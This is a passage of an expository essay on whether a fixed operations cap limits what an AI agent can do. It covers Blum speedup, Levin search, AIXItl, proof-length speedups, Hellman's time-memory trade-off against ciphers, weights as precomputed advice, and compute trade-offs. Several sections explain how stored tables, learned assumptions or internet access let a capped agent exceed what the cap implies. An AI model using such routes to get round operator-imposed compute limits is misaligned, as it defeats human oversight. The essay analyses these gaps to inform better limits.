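Faster programs exist because the first k programs eventually stop affecting the answers. After some input, every one of them that will ever be crossed off has already been crossed off. A program that stores the list of those crossed off and the answers up to that input can ignore the first k programs from then on. It only has to test the others, for at most h(n − k − 1) steps each, and for large n it takes fewer than h(n − k) steps in total. If k = i + 1, this total is less than the logarithm of the time that program i takes.

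For any k, one of the 2^k possible lists of crossed-off programs is right. But to pick it, we would have to know whether certain programs will ever finish quickly enough on some future input, and no program can always determine this. Blum later proved that, for large enough speedups, no procedure can turn every program for such a function into a faster one. Van Emde Boas's *Ten Years of Speedup* surveys this and related results.

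Blum made up these functions to prove the theorem, and nobody needs to compute them. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves this way. For some problems we can prove it. One is the first section's search for a 0 in a list of digits, where simply reading from left to right comes within a constant factor of the lower bound. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) knows of no natural class of problems with a proven speedup like Blum's on a general model of computation. (The linear speedup theorem applies to natural problems, but only because it makes each step larger.)

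A cap also allows few repeated speedups of this size. The logarithm of 10^25 is about 83, the logarithm of 83 is about 6, and the logarithm of that is below 3. On any input, only a few programs in the endless sequence can improve on the one before, and the rest become faster only on later inputs. On those later inputs, usually none of the programs can finish within the cap, because every program for Blum's function takes more than 10^25 steps on all but finitely many inputs.

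### Larger budgets that buy nothing

A related result, the gap theorem, shows that some budgets can grow enormously without making any new problem solvable. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin discovered it independently. In one version, there is a computable budget t(n) such that every problem solvable in 2^t(n) steps is also solvable in t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. Here too, any other computable increase can replace the exponential.

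The proof finds a stretch of time in which no program finishes. For inputs of n bits, it uses only the first n programs. With n = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs and ten programs, so there are at most 10,240 different running times. If time is divided into consecutive ranges, each running from some number s to 2^s, then at least one of the first 10,241 ranges contains none of these running times. Let t(10) be the start of that range. On every 10-bit input, each of the ten programs either finishes within t(10) steps or takes more than 2^t(10). Every program is among the first n once n is large enough, and from then on, raising the limit from t(n) to 2^t(n) steps doesn't let it finish on any more inputs.

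This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that n³ steps solve problems that n² steps can't. That theorem covers only budgets that a program can work out without exceeding them, because the program in its proof has to stop imitating another program when the budget runs out. Ordinary formulas such as n² and 2^n meet this condition, but the budget in the gap theorem doesn't, because confirming that a range is empty means running programs until the end of the range, long after t(n).

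A fixed cap such as 10^25 operations is easy to compute, so the gap theorem gives an operator no reason to think that raising the cap would be harmless. No program can always answer the earlier question about programs run on their own code within 10^25 operations, but a budget a hundred times larger would probably be enough.

### The best program under a finite cap

Blum's sequence needs longer and longer programs and infinitely many inputs. If we limit program length, the number of steps and the set of inputs, there are only finitely many programs to compare. We can score each by its average result, and at least one has the highest score.

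Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose this as the standard of success for AI. Economists and philosophers usually define a rational agent as one that always takes the action with the best expected result. No real chess program can do that under tournament rules, because working out the best move may take 10^50 times too long, and the program would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best move. A program l is bounded-optimal on a machine M if it maximises

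> V(l, M, E),

its average score when M runs it in the set of situations E. On a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters, but nobody knows which.

They could find the best program for a much simpler machine that sorts mail. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives, and it can choose among several reading methods, with slower methods being more accurate. Suppose one method scores 0.5 and takes five seconds, while another scores 0.7 and takes seven, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slower method finishes before the next letter arrives 30% of the time, so its average score is 0.21. The faster one finishes 50% of the time, so it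 averages 0.25.

The machine can also run several methods in turn and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian simulated this with 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Finding that sequence took little work because they searched only combinations of ready-made parts rather than every program the machine could run.

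They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on large enough problems as any other program does on the original machine. It is easier to prove that a program meets this standard, but the fixed factor may be large.

So a cap does limit how good an agent's decisions can be. If the agent's storage and the situations it may face are also limited, no program can score higher than the bounded-optimal one. An operator can't use this limit without knowing the highest score, and the obvious way to find it is to test every program. Testing every 1,000-bit program on a single test case, with 10^25 operations allowed for each, would take about 10^326 operations, although the best program itself would use no more than 10^25.

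### Trying every program

In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of NP-completeness, found a better way to search through programs. It works for any problem whose answers a program can check quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a number. The search runs all programs side by side and checks whatever they print. Each program gets a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of its length. If some program of length ℓ finds and checks an answer in T steps, the search succeeds within about

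> 2^ℓ × T steps.

The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the input, so Levin's search is as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a constant factor. If P = NP, it already finds a solution to every solvable 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, even though nobody knows which of the programs it runs finds the solutions.

A cap makes that constant the main obstacle. The agent's budget is about 2^83 operations, so if one step takes one operation, the program's length and the logarithm of its running time can add up to at most 83:

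| Length of the program | Longest running time the search can reach |
|---|---|
| 83 bits | 1 step |
| 60 bits | 2^23, or about 8 million steps |
| 40 bits | 2^43, or about 9 trillion steps |
| 20 bits | 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18 steps |

Sixty bits hold fewer than eight characters of text. The agent's own model, with 10^11 parameters of 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits.

How much fits into 60 bits depends on the programming language. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin notes that each bit the language wastes doubles the search time. He doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so he argues that they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He leaves open whether every search program for a problem like 3-SAT is ten times slower than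 some other program on infinitely many inputs.

Knowledge can shorten the search. Suppose a useful program takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 50 bits with a library of ready-made routines. The library makes Levin's search 2^950 times faster. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this idea to language models that reason in text. They prove that the greatest possible speedup from training is 2^n, where n is the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. Their theory assumes that the agent can reliably check its answers, which it can't do in many real tasks.

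They also point out that with unlimited time an agent wouldn't have to learn anything for such tasks. It could prove a theorem by trying every possible proof, without having studied any mathematics. Under a tight cap, success depends heavily on what the agent already knows.

### Searching with proofs

An agent can't use Levin's search directly to choose an action, because it often can't check whether an action is good before taking it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Marcus Hutter's AIXItl, which uses proofs instead. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly.

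AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the future reward. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through all strings up to a chosen length and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program's estimates are never too high.
2. At each decision, it runs every program that has such a proof and is short enough.
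3. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a useless program from winning every time by printing a huge number. AIXItl's choice then has an estimate at least as high as that of any program that meets the conditions. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, while the winning program alone would need only t. With l = 60 and t = 2^23, a single decision would use all the operations the agent has.

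The first stage takes even more computation, on the order of L² × 2^L steps for proofs of up to L bits. Ignoring constant factors, 10^25 operations are enough for proofs of up to 70 bits, or about nine characters. But each proof has to describe the program it is about, so it will normally be much longer than the program.

AIXItl's guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. AIXItl may never follow a program that chooses excellent actions, because the program lacks a proof that its estimates are sound or because those estimates are too low. A program may also have to take over halfway through another program's plan, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares to continuing someone else's game of chess.

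For exactly specified problems, Hutter found a way to avoid the factor 2^ℓ in Levin's search. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from any correct program, however slow. One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs and looks for ones that show that some other program gives the same answers within a stated time. A second, also with 10%, calculates those times for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the shortest guaranteed time so far. If a program p has a proof and a guaranteed time t_p(x) on input x, the whole procedure takes at most

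> 5 × t_p(x) + d × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c steps,

where d and c depend on p and its proof but not on x.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2n³ operations. Nobody knows whether any program can do it in about n² log n. If such a program exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's procedure already runs within five times that program's guaranteed time on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the program.

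This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because the procedure ignores programs without a proof. For Blum's function, some program is much faster than the procedure, but that program can't be proved correct from the chosen axioms.

The overhead is now in the constant c, which Hutter estimates at around 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² for a proof of L bits, again leaving out a constant factor. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c is about 10^309. With 10^25 operations, the procedure can search proofs of up to 64 bits. Hutter admits that these constants are tremendous, but he thinks the method might still be useful with care, since researchers have applied Levin's search with some success.

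All these methods are general, but they search blindly. Training a neural network doesn't, because the backward pass computes how to adjust every weight. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best network of a given size, but it finds good ones with trillions of bits, which no blind search could reach. The number of operations a universal search needs therefore doesn't limit how good a capped agent can be, but it does prevent anyone from using such a search to find out how far an agent is from the best one possible.

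### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

An operator might cap the length of an agent's reasoning and hope to limit which conclusions it can reach. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a result that shows how much depends on what the agent may assume. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Take this statement:

> This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10^25 symbols.

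If the statement had a proof of fewer than 10^25 symbols, we could check that proof within Peano arithmetic and so prove the statement false, which would make the axioms inconsistent. So if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true. It can even be proved in Peano arithmetic, by listing every string of fewer than 10^25 symbols and checking that none is a proof of the statement. But any proof of it has at least 10^25 symbols, so an agent that spends more than one operation on each symbol can't write one down within its limit on operations.

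If we add one axiom, "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the argument in the last paragraph becomes a proof short enough to write out in full.

No computable formula limits how much a new axiom can shorten proofs. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a simple argument for this in 1971. Let A be an axiom that the old system can't prove. For any statement s, "A or s" has a very short proof in the new system, since A is an axiom there. The old system can prove "A or s" exactly when s follows from the old axioms together with "not A". If a computable formula limited the length of the old system's shortest proof, a program could check all proofs up to that length and find out whether s follows. But no program can do this for every s if the axioms are consistent and include Peano arithmetic.

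The effect also occurs with statements that don't refer to their own proofs. Harvey Friedman found one about lists of trees (diagrams that branch out from a single point) in which the first tree has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on. It states that, for some number n, every such list of n trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one. This has a short proof in a system stronger than Peano arithmetic, but the shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least as many symbols as the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

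A limit on the length of a proof rules out a conclusion only for a fixed set of axioms. A language model's assumptions can come from its training, its instructions or search results, so they aren't fixed, and one extra assumption can replace a very long argument. A limit of a thousand tokens of reasoning might prevent a model from deriving a result, but the model could still use that result if it had learned it in training or found it in a search.

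Longer reasoning can't always supply the missing axiom either. Gödel proved in 1931 that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. An agent that starts with only those axioms has to accept the new one without proof, and if it accepts a false one, it gets short proofs of false statements too.

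## How much can work done in advance replace work at run time?

An agent can skip a calculation if someone has already done it and stored the result. Chess endgames are the extreme case. In 2018 volunteers finished tables that cover every position with up to seven pieces, storing more than 4 × 10^14 positions in about 18 terabytes. Programs build them backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position the opponent loses, and lost if every move leads to one the opponent wins.

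In one chess position with seven pieces, the forced mate takes 549 moves. No search with 10^25 operations could look that far ahead by trying every move, but a program with a table of positions solved in advance needs only a few reads to choose each move. The method doesn't extend to the full game, which starts with 32 pieces, because each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about 100.

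A cap on run-time operations doesn't count the work of building the table, so what a capped agent can do also depends on what it might start with.

### What advice can and can't do

In complexity theory, advice is information prepared ahead of time and given to a program along with its input. Preparing it can take any amount of work. In the standard definition, advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, so all inputs of the same length share one advice string. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. These are also the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, since the advice can describe the circuit for each input length.

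The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is a practical example. It checks a number using a second number, called a base. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number fails with at least three quarters of them. Programs usually pick several bases at random and accept a tiny risk of error. But mathematicians have shown that every composite number below 3 × 10^24 fails with at least one of the 13 primes from 2 to 41, so a program that stores those primes and uses them as bases makes no errors in that range.

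Advice can even contain answers that no program can compute. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can ask, for a string of n ones, whether program n ever halts. This is the halting problem in another notation, so it is undecidable. But there is only one such string of each length, so one bit of advice per length is enough to record whether program n halts. A program then only has to print that bit. The definition requires only that the right bits exist, even though nobody has a method for finding them all.

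A program with s bits of advice can compute at most 2^s different functions, because there are only 2^s strings of s bits. There are 2^(2^100) yes-or-no functions of 100 bits, so a program that can compute every one of them, given the right advice, needs at least 2^100 bits of advice (about 10^30), however long it runs.

A program that isn't given s bits of advice can guess them, and it guesses right with a probability of 1/2^s. So if no capped program without advice succeeds with a probability above p, no capped program with s bits of advice can succeed with a probability above 2^s × p. With 10^25 tests, the chance of finding a random 128-bit key is at most one in 34 trillion. Ten bits of advice can raise this to at most one in 33 billion, even if they describe the key itself. With 45 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the chance of success.

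Experts also doubt that advice makes NP-complete problems easy. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if these problems belong to P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of apparently harder classes, collapses to its second level. Few theorists expect that collapse.

### Finding keys with a table

*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) showed how to prepare for attacks on a cipher before knowing which key to look for. The main example was DES, then the US encryption standard, which has 2^56 possible keys. An attacker could try every key in each attack, or store a table with an entry for every key. After a single precomputation of about 2^56 steps, Hellman's method needs about 2^37 stored entries and about 2^37 steps to find each key.

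The attacker needs to know how the secret key encrypts some fixed text, such as eight blanks. DES turns this text into 64 bits. If the attacker drops eight of them, the other 56 can serve as a new key. Let f(K) be the new key that comes from K in this way. It takes one encryption to compute f, but to reverse it the attacker has to break the cipher. The method goes as follows:

1. Choose a key at random, apply f to it t times, and store only the first and last keys of this chain.
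2. Do the same for m starting keys, and sort the stored pairs by their last key.
3. To find a secret key K, work out f(K) from the encrypted text, then keep applying f until the result matches a stored last key.
4. Return to the start of that chain and apply f until f(K) appears. The key just before it is probably K.

In a toy version, the keys are the numbers from 0 to 99, and f(K) is the last two digits of K² + 7. A chain that starts at 3 continues with 16, 63, 76 and 83, and the attacker stores only 3 and 83. Suppose f(K) is 76. Applying f again gives 83, the stored last key, so the attacker starts again from 3 and finds 63 just before 76. The attacker still has to test 63, because f(13) is also 76.

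Longer chains save memory, but two chains that reach the same key are identical from then on. A new chain meets an earlier chain in its table with a probability of about mt²/N, where N is the number of possible keys. Hellman therefore sets both m and t to the cube root of N, about 400,000 for DES. One table then covers about one key in 500,000, so the attacker needs at least 400,000 tables, each with its own rule for dropping bits. The tables together hold about 1.7 × 10^11 pairs of keys, which would fit on one 3-terabyte disk today.

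The tables may still not cover every key. Hellman tried the method on a reduced version of DES with 1,024 keys, and 20 tables of ten chains each covered 81% of the keys.

Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $4 million could prepare the tables for DES in roughly a year and then find 100 keys a day, at around $10 each. Finding each key by trying them all would have cost about $5,000. The tables would be a waste for a single key, because preparing them takes as much work as trying every key.

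A simple defence is for the sender to mix a fresh random value into each message before encrypting it. This makes the tables useless, because they work only for a text that the attacker fixed in advance. Websites similarly add random "salt" to protect stored passwords. The operator of a capped agent can also add random values, provided they are generated after the agent's weights and files are final.

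### If preparation costs nothing

Cryptographers' guarantees about every attacker limited to a given number of operations can fail, at least in theory, if the limit excludes work done in advance. Bernstein and Lange (2013) point out in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that the standard definitions count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it.

For AES-128, a widely used cipher with 128-bit keys, Hellman's method takes about 2^85 steps and 2^85 stored entries. The usual definition adds the size of the tables to the number of steps, which hardly changes the total. So an attack exists that takes about 5 × 10^25 operations, compared with 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, for trying every key. If someone gave the agent the tables, it would find a key about one time in five with its 10^25 operations.

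Some possible programs can attack the cipher more effectively than by guessing keys, contrary to the assumption behind the earlier guarantee for a million encrypted files.

The same happens with P-256, a common standard for digital signatures. The usual attack takes about 2^128 operations, while Bernstein and Lange describe one that takes about 2^86 after about 2^170 operations of precomputation.

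They also say that users need not worry. Preparing the attack on AES-128 takes as much work as trying every key, and preparing the one on P-256 takes about 4 trillion times as much work as the usual attack. The usual security estimates remain plausible for attacks that someone can find, and cryptographers have looked hard for those.

To repair the definitions, Bernstein and Lange recommend considering how an attacker would construct the attack and measuring the resources it uses as chip area multiplied by running time. A huge table takes up a huge area, and processors filling that area could try about as many keys in the same time without a table. By this measure, precomputation brings almost no benefit for attacks that usually succeed.

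### Weights as advice

A trained model's weights are a kind of advice. They exist before the agent sees its task, they serve every input, and the run-time count excludes the work that produced them. The agent's weights give it 1.6 trillion bits of advice. By the counting argument, no choice of weights lets the same network compute more than a tiny share of the yes-or-no functions of 41 bits, since each of these functions is a list of 2.2 trillion answers. That is a very loose limit. (The lookup tables that some models use alongside their weights add more advice, and a count of FLOP misses the reads.)

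Training is only partly comparable to advice because training has a compute budget too. In theory, advice may contain facts that no computation could find, while training can store only what it computes within its budget or picks up from the data. However, the data record centuries of human experiments, proofs and mistakes, and counts of training compute don't include that work.

Weights also generalise, unlike lookup tables. Hellman's tables for one cipher don't help with another, and an endgame table doesn't cover positions with one more piece. A network that is too small to store every answer has to learn rules that produce them, and some of those rules also work on new inputs. But learning rules this way sacrifices accuracy. A trained network is usually right on inputs that resemble its training data, while the advice in the definition of P/poly has to give the right answer on every input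 of a given length.

So the theory of advice allows weights to replace an enormous amount of run-time work, but we need experiments to find out how much they replace in practice.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess is a good test because a network can't memorise the full game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches ahead, spent 50 milliseconds rating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and would have taken 24 years on one processor. Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers to predict the rating from the position and the move. To play, a transformer rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without explicitly examining any later position.

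| Player | Rating against bots on Lichess | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 9 million parameters | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Transformer with 136 million parameters | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions also occurred in the training data, so memorization can't explain the results. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network's rating against bots was lower because bots don't resign lost games as people do, the two groups of players have separate rating histories, and bots may punish tactical slips more severely.

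The network also has trouble finishing games. If several moves all seem certain to win, it may start one plan and switch to another on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by consulting Stockfish when the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so even this player used a little search.

The largest network probably uses more operations than Stockfish, its teacher. With about 30 legal moves and 79 tokens for each, the network performs around 10^12 operations to choose a move. Stockfish spends about 1.5 seconds on the same position, which is perhaps 10^10 simple instructions on one processor core. A cap on operations would therefore favour Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues call their own models impractically slow for computer tournaments. The network would have the advantage under a cap on serial depth, because it replaces a long search with a single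 round of predictions in 16 layers.

Search at run time still helps. In the same study, Leela Chess Zero, another engine, reached a rating of 2418 in a tournament between programs when it evaluated positions with a network alone. With 400 simulations per move, it reached 2858. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, which also searches, as the strongest chess engine of its time.

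### Exchange rates

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much run-time work extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used the AlphaZero method, in which a network plays against itself, a search finds better moves than the network would have chosen, and the network learns to choose those moves without searching. Each round of training therefore stores some of the results of search in the network's weights.

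Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. Some of these versions played on the largest board, searching between 1 and 512 positions per move. At a given playing strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much search. If an operator cut such a player's run-time budget by a factor of 225, a developer could compensate with about 100 times as much training compute. The exchange stops when the search has shrunk to one position.

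Jones had assumed that improving play took much less compute at run time than in training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones thinks the key difference is that a search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

For AI more broadly, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares several techniques for reducing either training or run-time compute by increasing the other. As a rule of thumb, each technique can reduce one by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes one of these techniques: training a smaller model on more data than would be best if only training compute mattered. The smaller model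 can perform as well as a larger one and uses fewer operations per token. Such trades have a limited range, often a few factors of ten according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Beyond that range, each further saving in one kind of compute requires more and more of the other.

Results for reasoning models vary. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300, about one fourteenth as many tokens. The difference in run-time operations is probably smaller, because models with less training are usually smaller and use fewer operations per token.

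The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a much worse rate for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures at a task. On a set of competition maths problems, 100 times more run-time compute raised scores from about 20% to 80%. By Ord's reading of the published charts, the same rise would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from February 2026, argues that strong conclusions are hard to draw from this, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

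Developers can also turn run-time work into training directly. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes how a developer can let a model spend extra computation on a task and then train models on the results, much as AlphaZero does with its searches. A cap on the finished agent doesn't count that extra computation. (Training to a given level also gets cheaper over time, which is a separate effect.)

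### Thinking before the question arrives

Preparation can also happen after training. An assistant that works with the same documents every day can study them before anyone asks about them. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting maths problems into the facts and the question. The model first saw only the facts and wrote down conclusions that might be useful. It then received the question with these notes in place of the original facts.

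On two sets of problems, one at school level and one from competitions, preparing in advance let the models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. However, OpenAI's o1 improved little, and five sets of notes prepared in advance generally worked better than ten. When a model could write long answers to the school problems, it did slightly better without notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the facts.

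With ten questions about the same facts, work done in advance cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. That figure measures money rather than operations, because it assumes that a token written while a user waits costs ten times as much as one written in advance. If an agent writes 4,000 tokens of notes that shorten each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200, the notes use as many tokens as they save over the first five questions, so they reduce total operations only from the sixth question on. However, a meter that starts only when a question arrives would show an 80% saving from the first question.

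### Bennett's logical depth

A theorem limits how much a fast process can add to what it starts with. It uses logical depth, a measure of the work that went into an object, which Charles Bennett proposed in 1988. In simplified form, the logical depth of a string at level s is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, among programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one that does. Unlike serial depth, logical depth describes the finished object.

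A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program for them simply contains them. An endgame table is probably deep. A short program can produce it from the rules of chess, but only after a long calculation, and a program that contains the table would be far too long to qualify. (Nobody has proved that there isn't a short and fast program for it.)

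Bennett's slow growth law says that a fast process is unlikely to make a deep object from shallow ones. Suppose coin tosses determine a program, which then runs for T steps on some data. Apart from small constants, the chance that

> depth of the output at level s₂ > depth of the data at level s₁ + T

is less than 2^−(s₂ − s₁), where s₂ is greater than s₁.

The proof uses the fact that a quick recipe for the data, followed by the program, is also a quick recipe for the output. This combined recipe fails to count only if it is much longer than necessary, and a random program rarely contains that much waste. Any particular program of k bits has a probability of 2^−k, so the law holds with certainty for all programs that are shorter than s₂ − s₁ bits by some constant.

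If a short program starts with shallow data and stops after 10^25 steps, then at a suitable level its output can't be much deeper than 10^25 steps. This guarantee doesn't extend to a trained model, because the weights are far too long to count as a short program, and if we treat them as data, we have to count their depth too. Weights from a training run of 10^26 operations could already be about 10^26 steps deep. The agent may then be able to write out something equally deep in very little time, just as a computer can copy an endgame table in hours.

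Depth also doesn't measure danger, since a stolen password is shallow and a simple plan to do harm may be too. No program can calculate the depth of every string, so an operator who wants a limit on the depth of the weights has to know how much work went into them.

### Limits on storage and preparation

The example of a random cipher key shows how much it helps to limit an agent's stored information and the work done to produce it, as well as its run-time operations. The example assumes that the cipher behaves like a random function and that the agent can only test keys and use what it has stored. In 1990 Andrew Yao proved that reversing a random one-to-one function with N possible inputs requires the amount of stored information multiplied by the number of run-time tests to be at least about N. Later proofs extended this to other functions and to attacks that succeed only sometimes. With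 S bits of storage and T tests, the chance of success is at most about S × T/N, ignoring some smaller factors.

The agent has T = 10^25, and its weights hold S = 1.6 × 10^12 bits. Suppose also that all preparation, including training, used at most 10^26 tests. The preparation and the agent together can then try at most 1.1 × 10^26 keys, so the chance that the right key is among them is at most 1.1 × 10^26/N.

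| What the operator limits | Highest chance of finding a 128-bit key | Highest chance of finding a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time tests only | No limit, since a complete table needs one lookup | No limit, for the same reason |
| Run-time tests and stored information | No useful limit | About 10^-40, apart from the smaller factors |
| Run-time tests and preparation | One in 3 trillion | About 10^-51 |

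The same reasoning covers problems other than keys. If the preparation took A operations and the agent performs B, a single program starting from the same raw data could do all the work in A + B operations. So if solving a problem from that data provably takes more than A + B operations, the agent cannot solve it, whatever its weights contain. This is the best argument for Aguirre's proposal to count all the computation behind an output. A limit on preparation also limits storage, because anything stored must either come from the raw data or be produced by the preparation.

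Operators can measure a file's size much more easily than they can trace how it was produced, so a limit on storage is still useful where records of earlier computation are incomplete. The limit has to cover everything the agent can read while it works. An agent with internet access has far more advice than its weights hold, including tables and proofs that took other people's computers years to produce.

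## How fast does the same amount of computation come to achieve more?

A cap of 10^25 operations allows more each year, because people keep finding programs that need fewer operations for the same result. Proofs that some problems have no fastest program don't show how quickly people find faster ones, so we have to measure the pace. Historical records usually mix the effects of better programs and faster computers, but only better programs let a fixed number of operations achieve more. If a problem took hours to solve in 2000 and seconds in 2020, the program may have improved, or the computer may just have been faster.

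### Old programs on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the effect of better programs from that of faster computers by running new programs on an old computer and old programs on a new one. SAT is a more general version of 3-SAT that allows conditions of any length. The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

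| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. If we count every problem that at least one of the three solvers in a group solved, both groups solved 124. Two decades of improvements in solvers therefore helped about as much as two decades of improvements in hardware.

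The relevant comparison for a cap on computation is between different programs on the same computer. Fifteen minutes on the Pentium allows about 4 × 10^11 clock cycles. Within that limit, the three old solvers solved 87 problems between them, and the three new ones solved 124. On the 2019 server the figures were 124 and 198, so the new solvers also made better use of a larger amount of computation.

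All six solvers learn from dead ends, an idea from the 1990s. A simple solver sets one variable after another and goes back a step when it reaches a contradiction. If setting both a and c to true causes a contradiction, the simple solver may run into it again every time it changes some other variable. A learning solver works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds the condition "not a or not c" to its list, so it never tries that combination again. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of both kinds in the same plain style. On the 2019 server, his simple solver solved 4 of the 200 problems and his learning solver solved 98.

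Fichte and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other problems or solvers. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT competition, yet on the old computer it solved fewer problems than siege did on the new one, possibly because its programmers had tuned it for modern hardware.

### Problems that more time didn't solve

Companies use mathematical programming to plan production, transport and power supply. Solving a linear program means finding the amounts, such as tonnes of each crude oil in a blend, that give the best total within given limits. In a mixed-integer program, some amounts, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem NP-hard.

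In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran the leading commercial solvers from both ends of that period on the same modern computer and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. Better algorithms made linear programs about 9 times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster (22% a year). Unchanged code ran about 20 times faster on the modern computer than on a Pentium III. Better algorithms and hardware together made linear programs about 180 times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 1,000 times faster.

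Speedups on individual problems can differ hugely from the averages. One mixed-integer problem runs no faster with the new solvers on the same machine. Another took 32 hours with an old solver on the Pentium, and takes under three seconds with a new solver on the modern computer. The old solver split this problem into 28,354 smaller ones, while the new one simplified it enough to solve it without splitting.

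The factor of 50 also leaves out the most important improvement, because it covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. In one standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Nobody knows how long the old ones would have needed, so any speed-up that includes these problems depends on how we score a failure. If we count each failure as a solution found at the time limit, the average speed-up is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. If we count each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit, the average is 8,125.

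This may help explain why other studies report much faster progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware, a factor of nearly 700,000. That result comes from a different collection of 1,892 problems and, according to the study, probably depends on the time limit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports a gain of between a thousandfold and a millionfold since the early 2000s, including hardware improvements.

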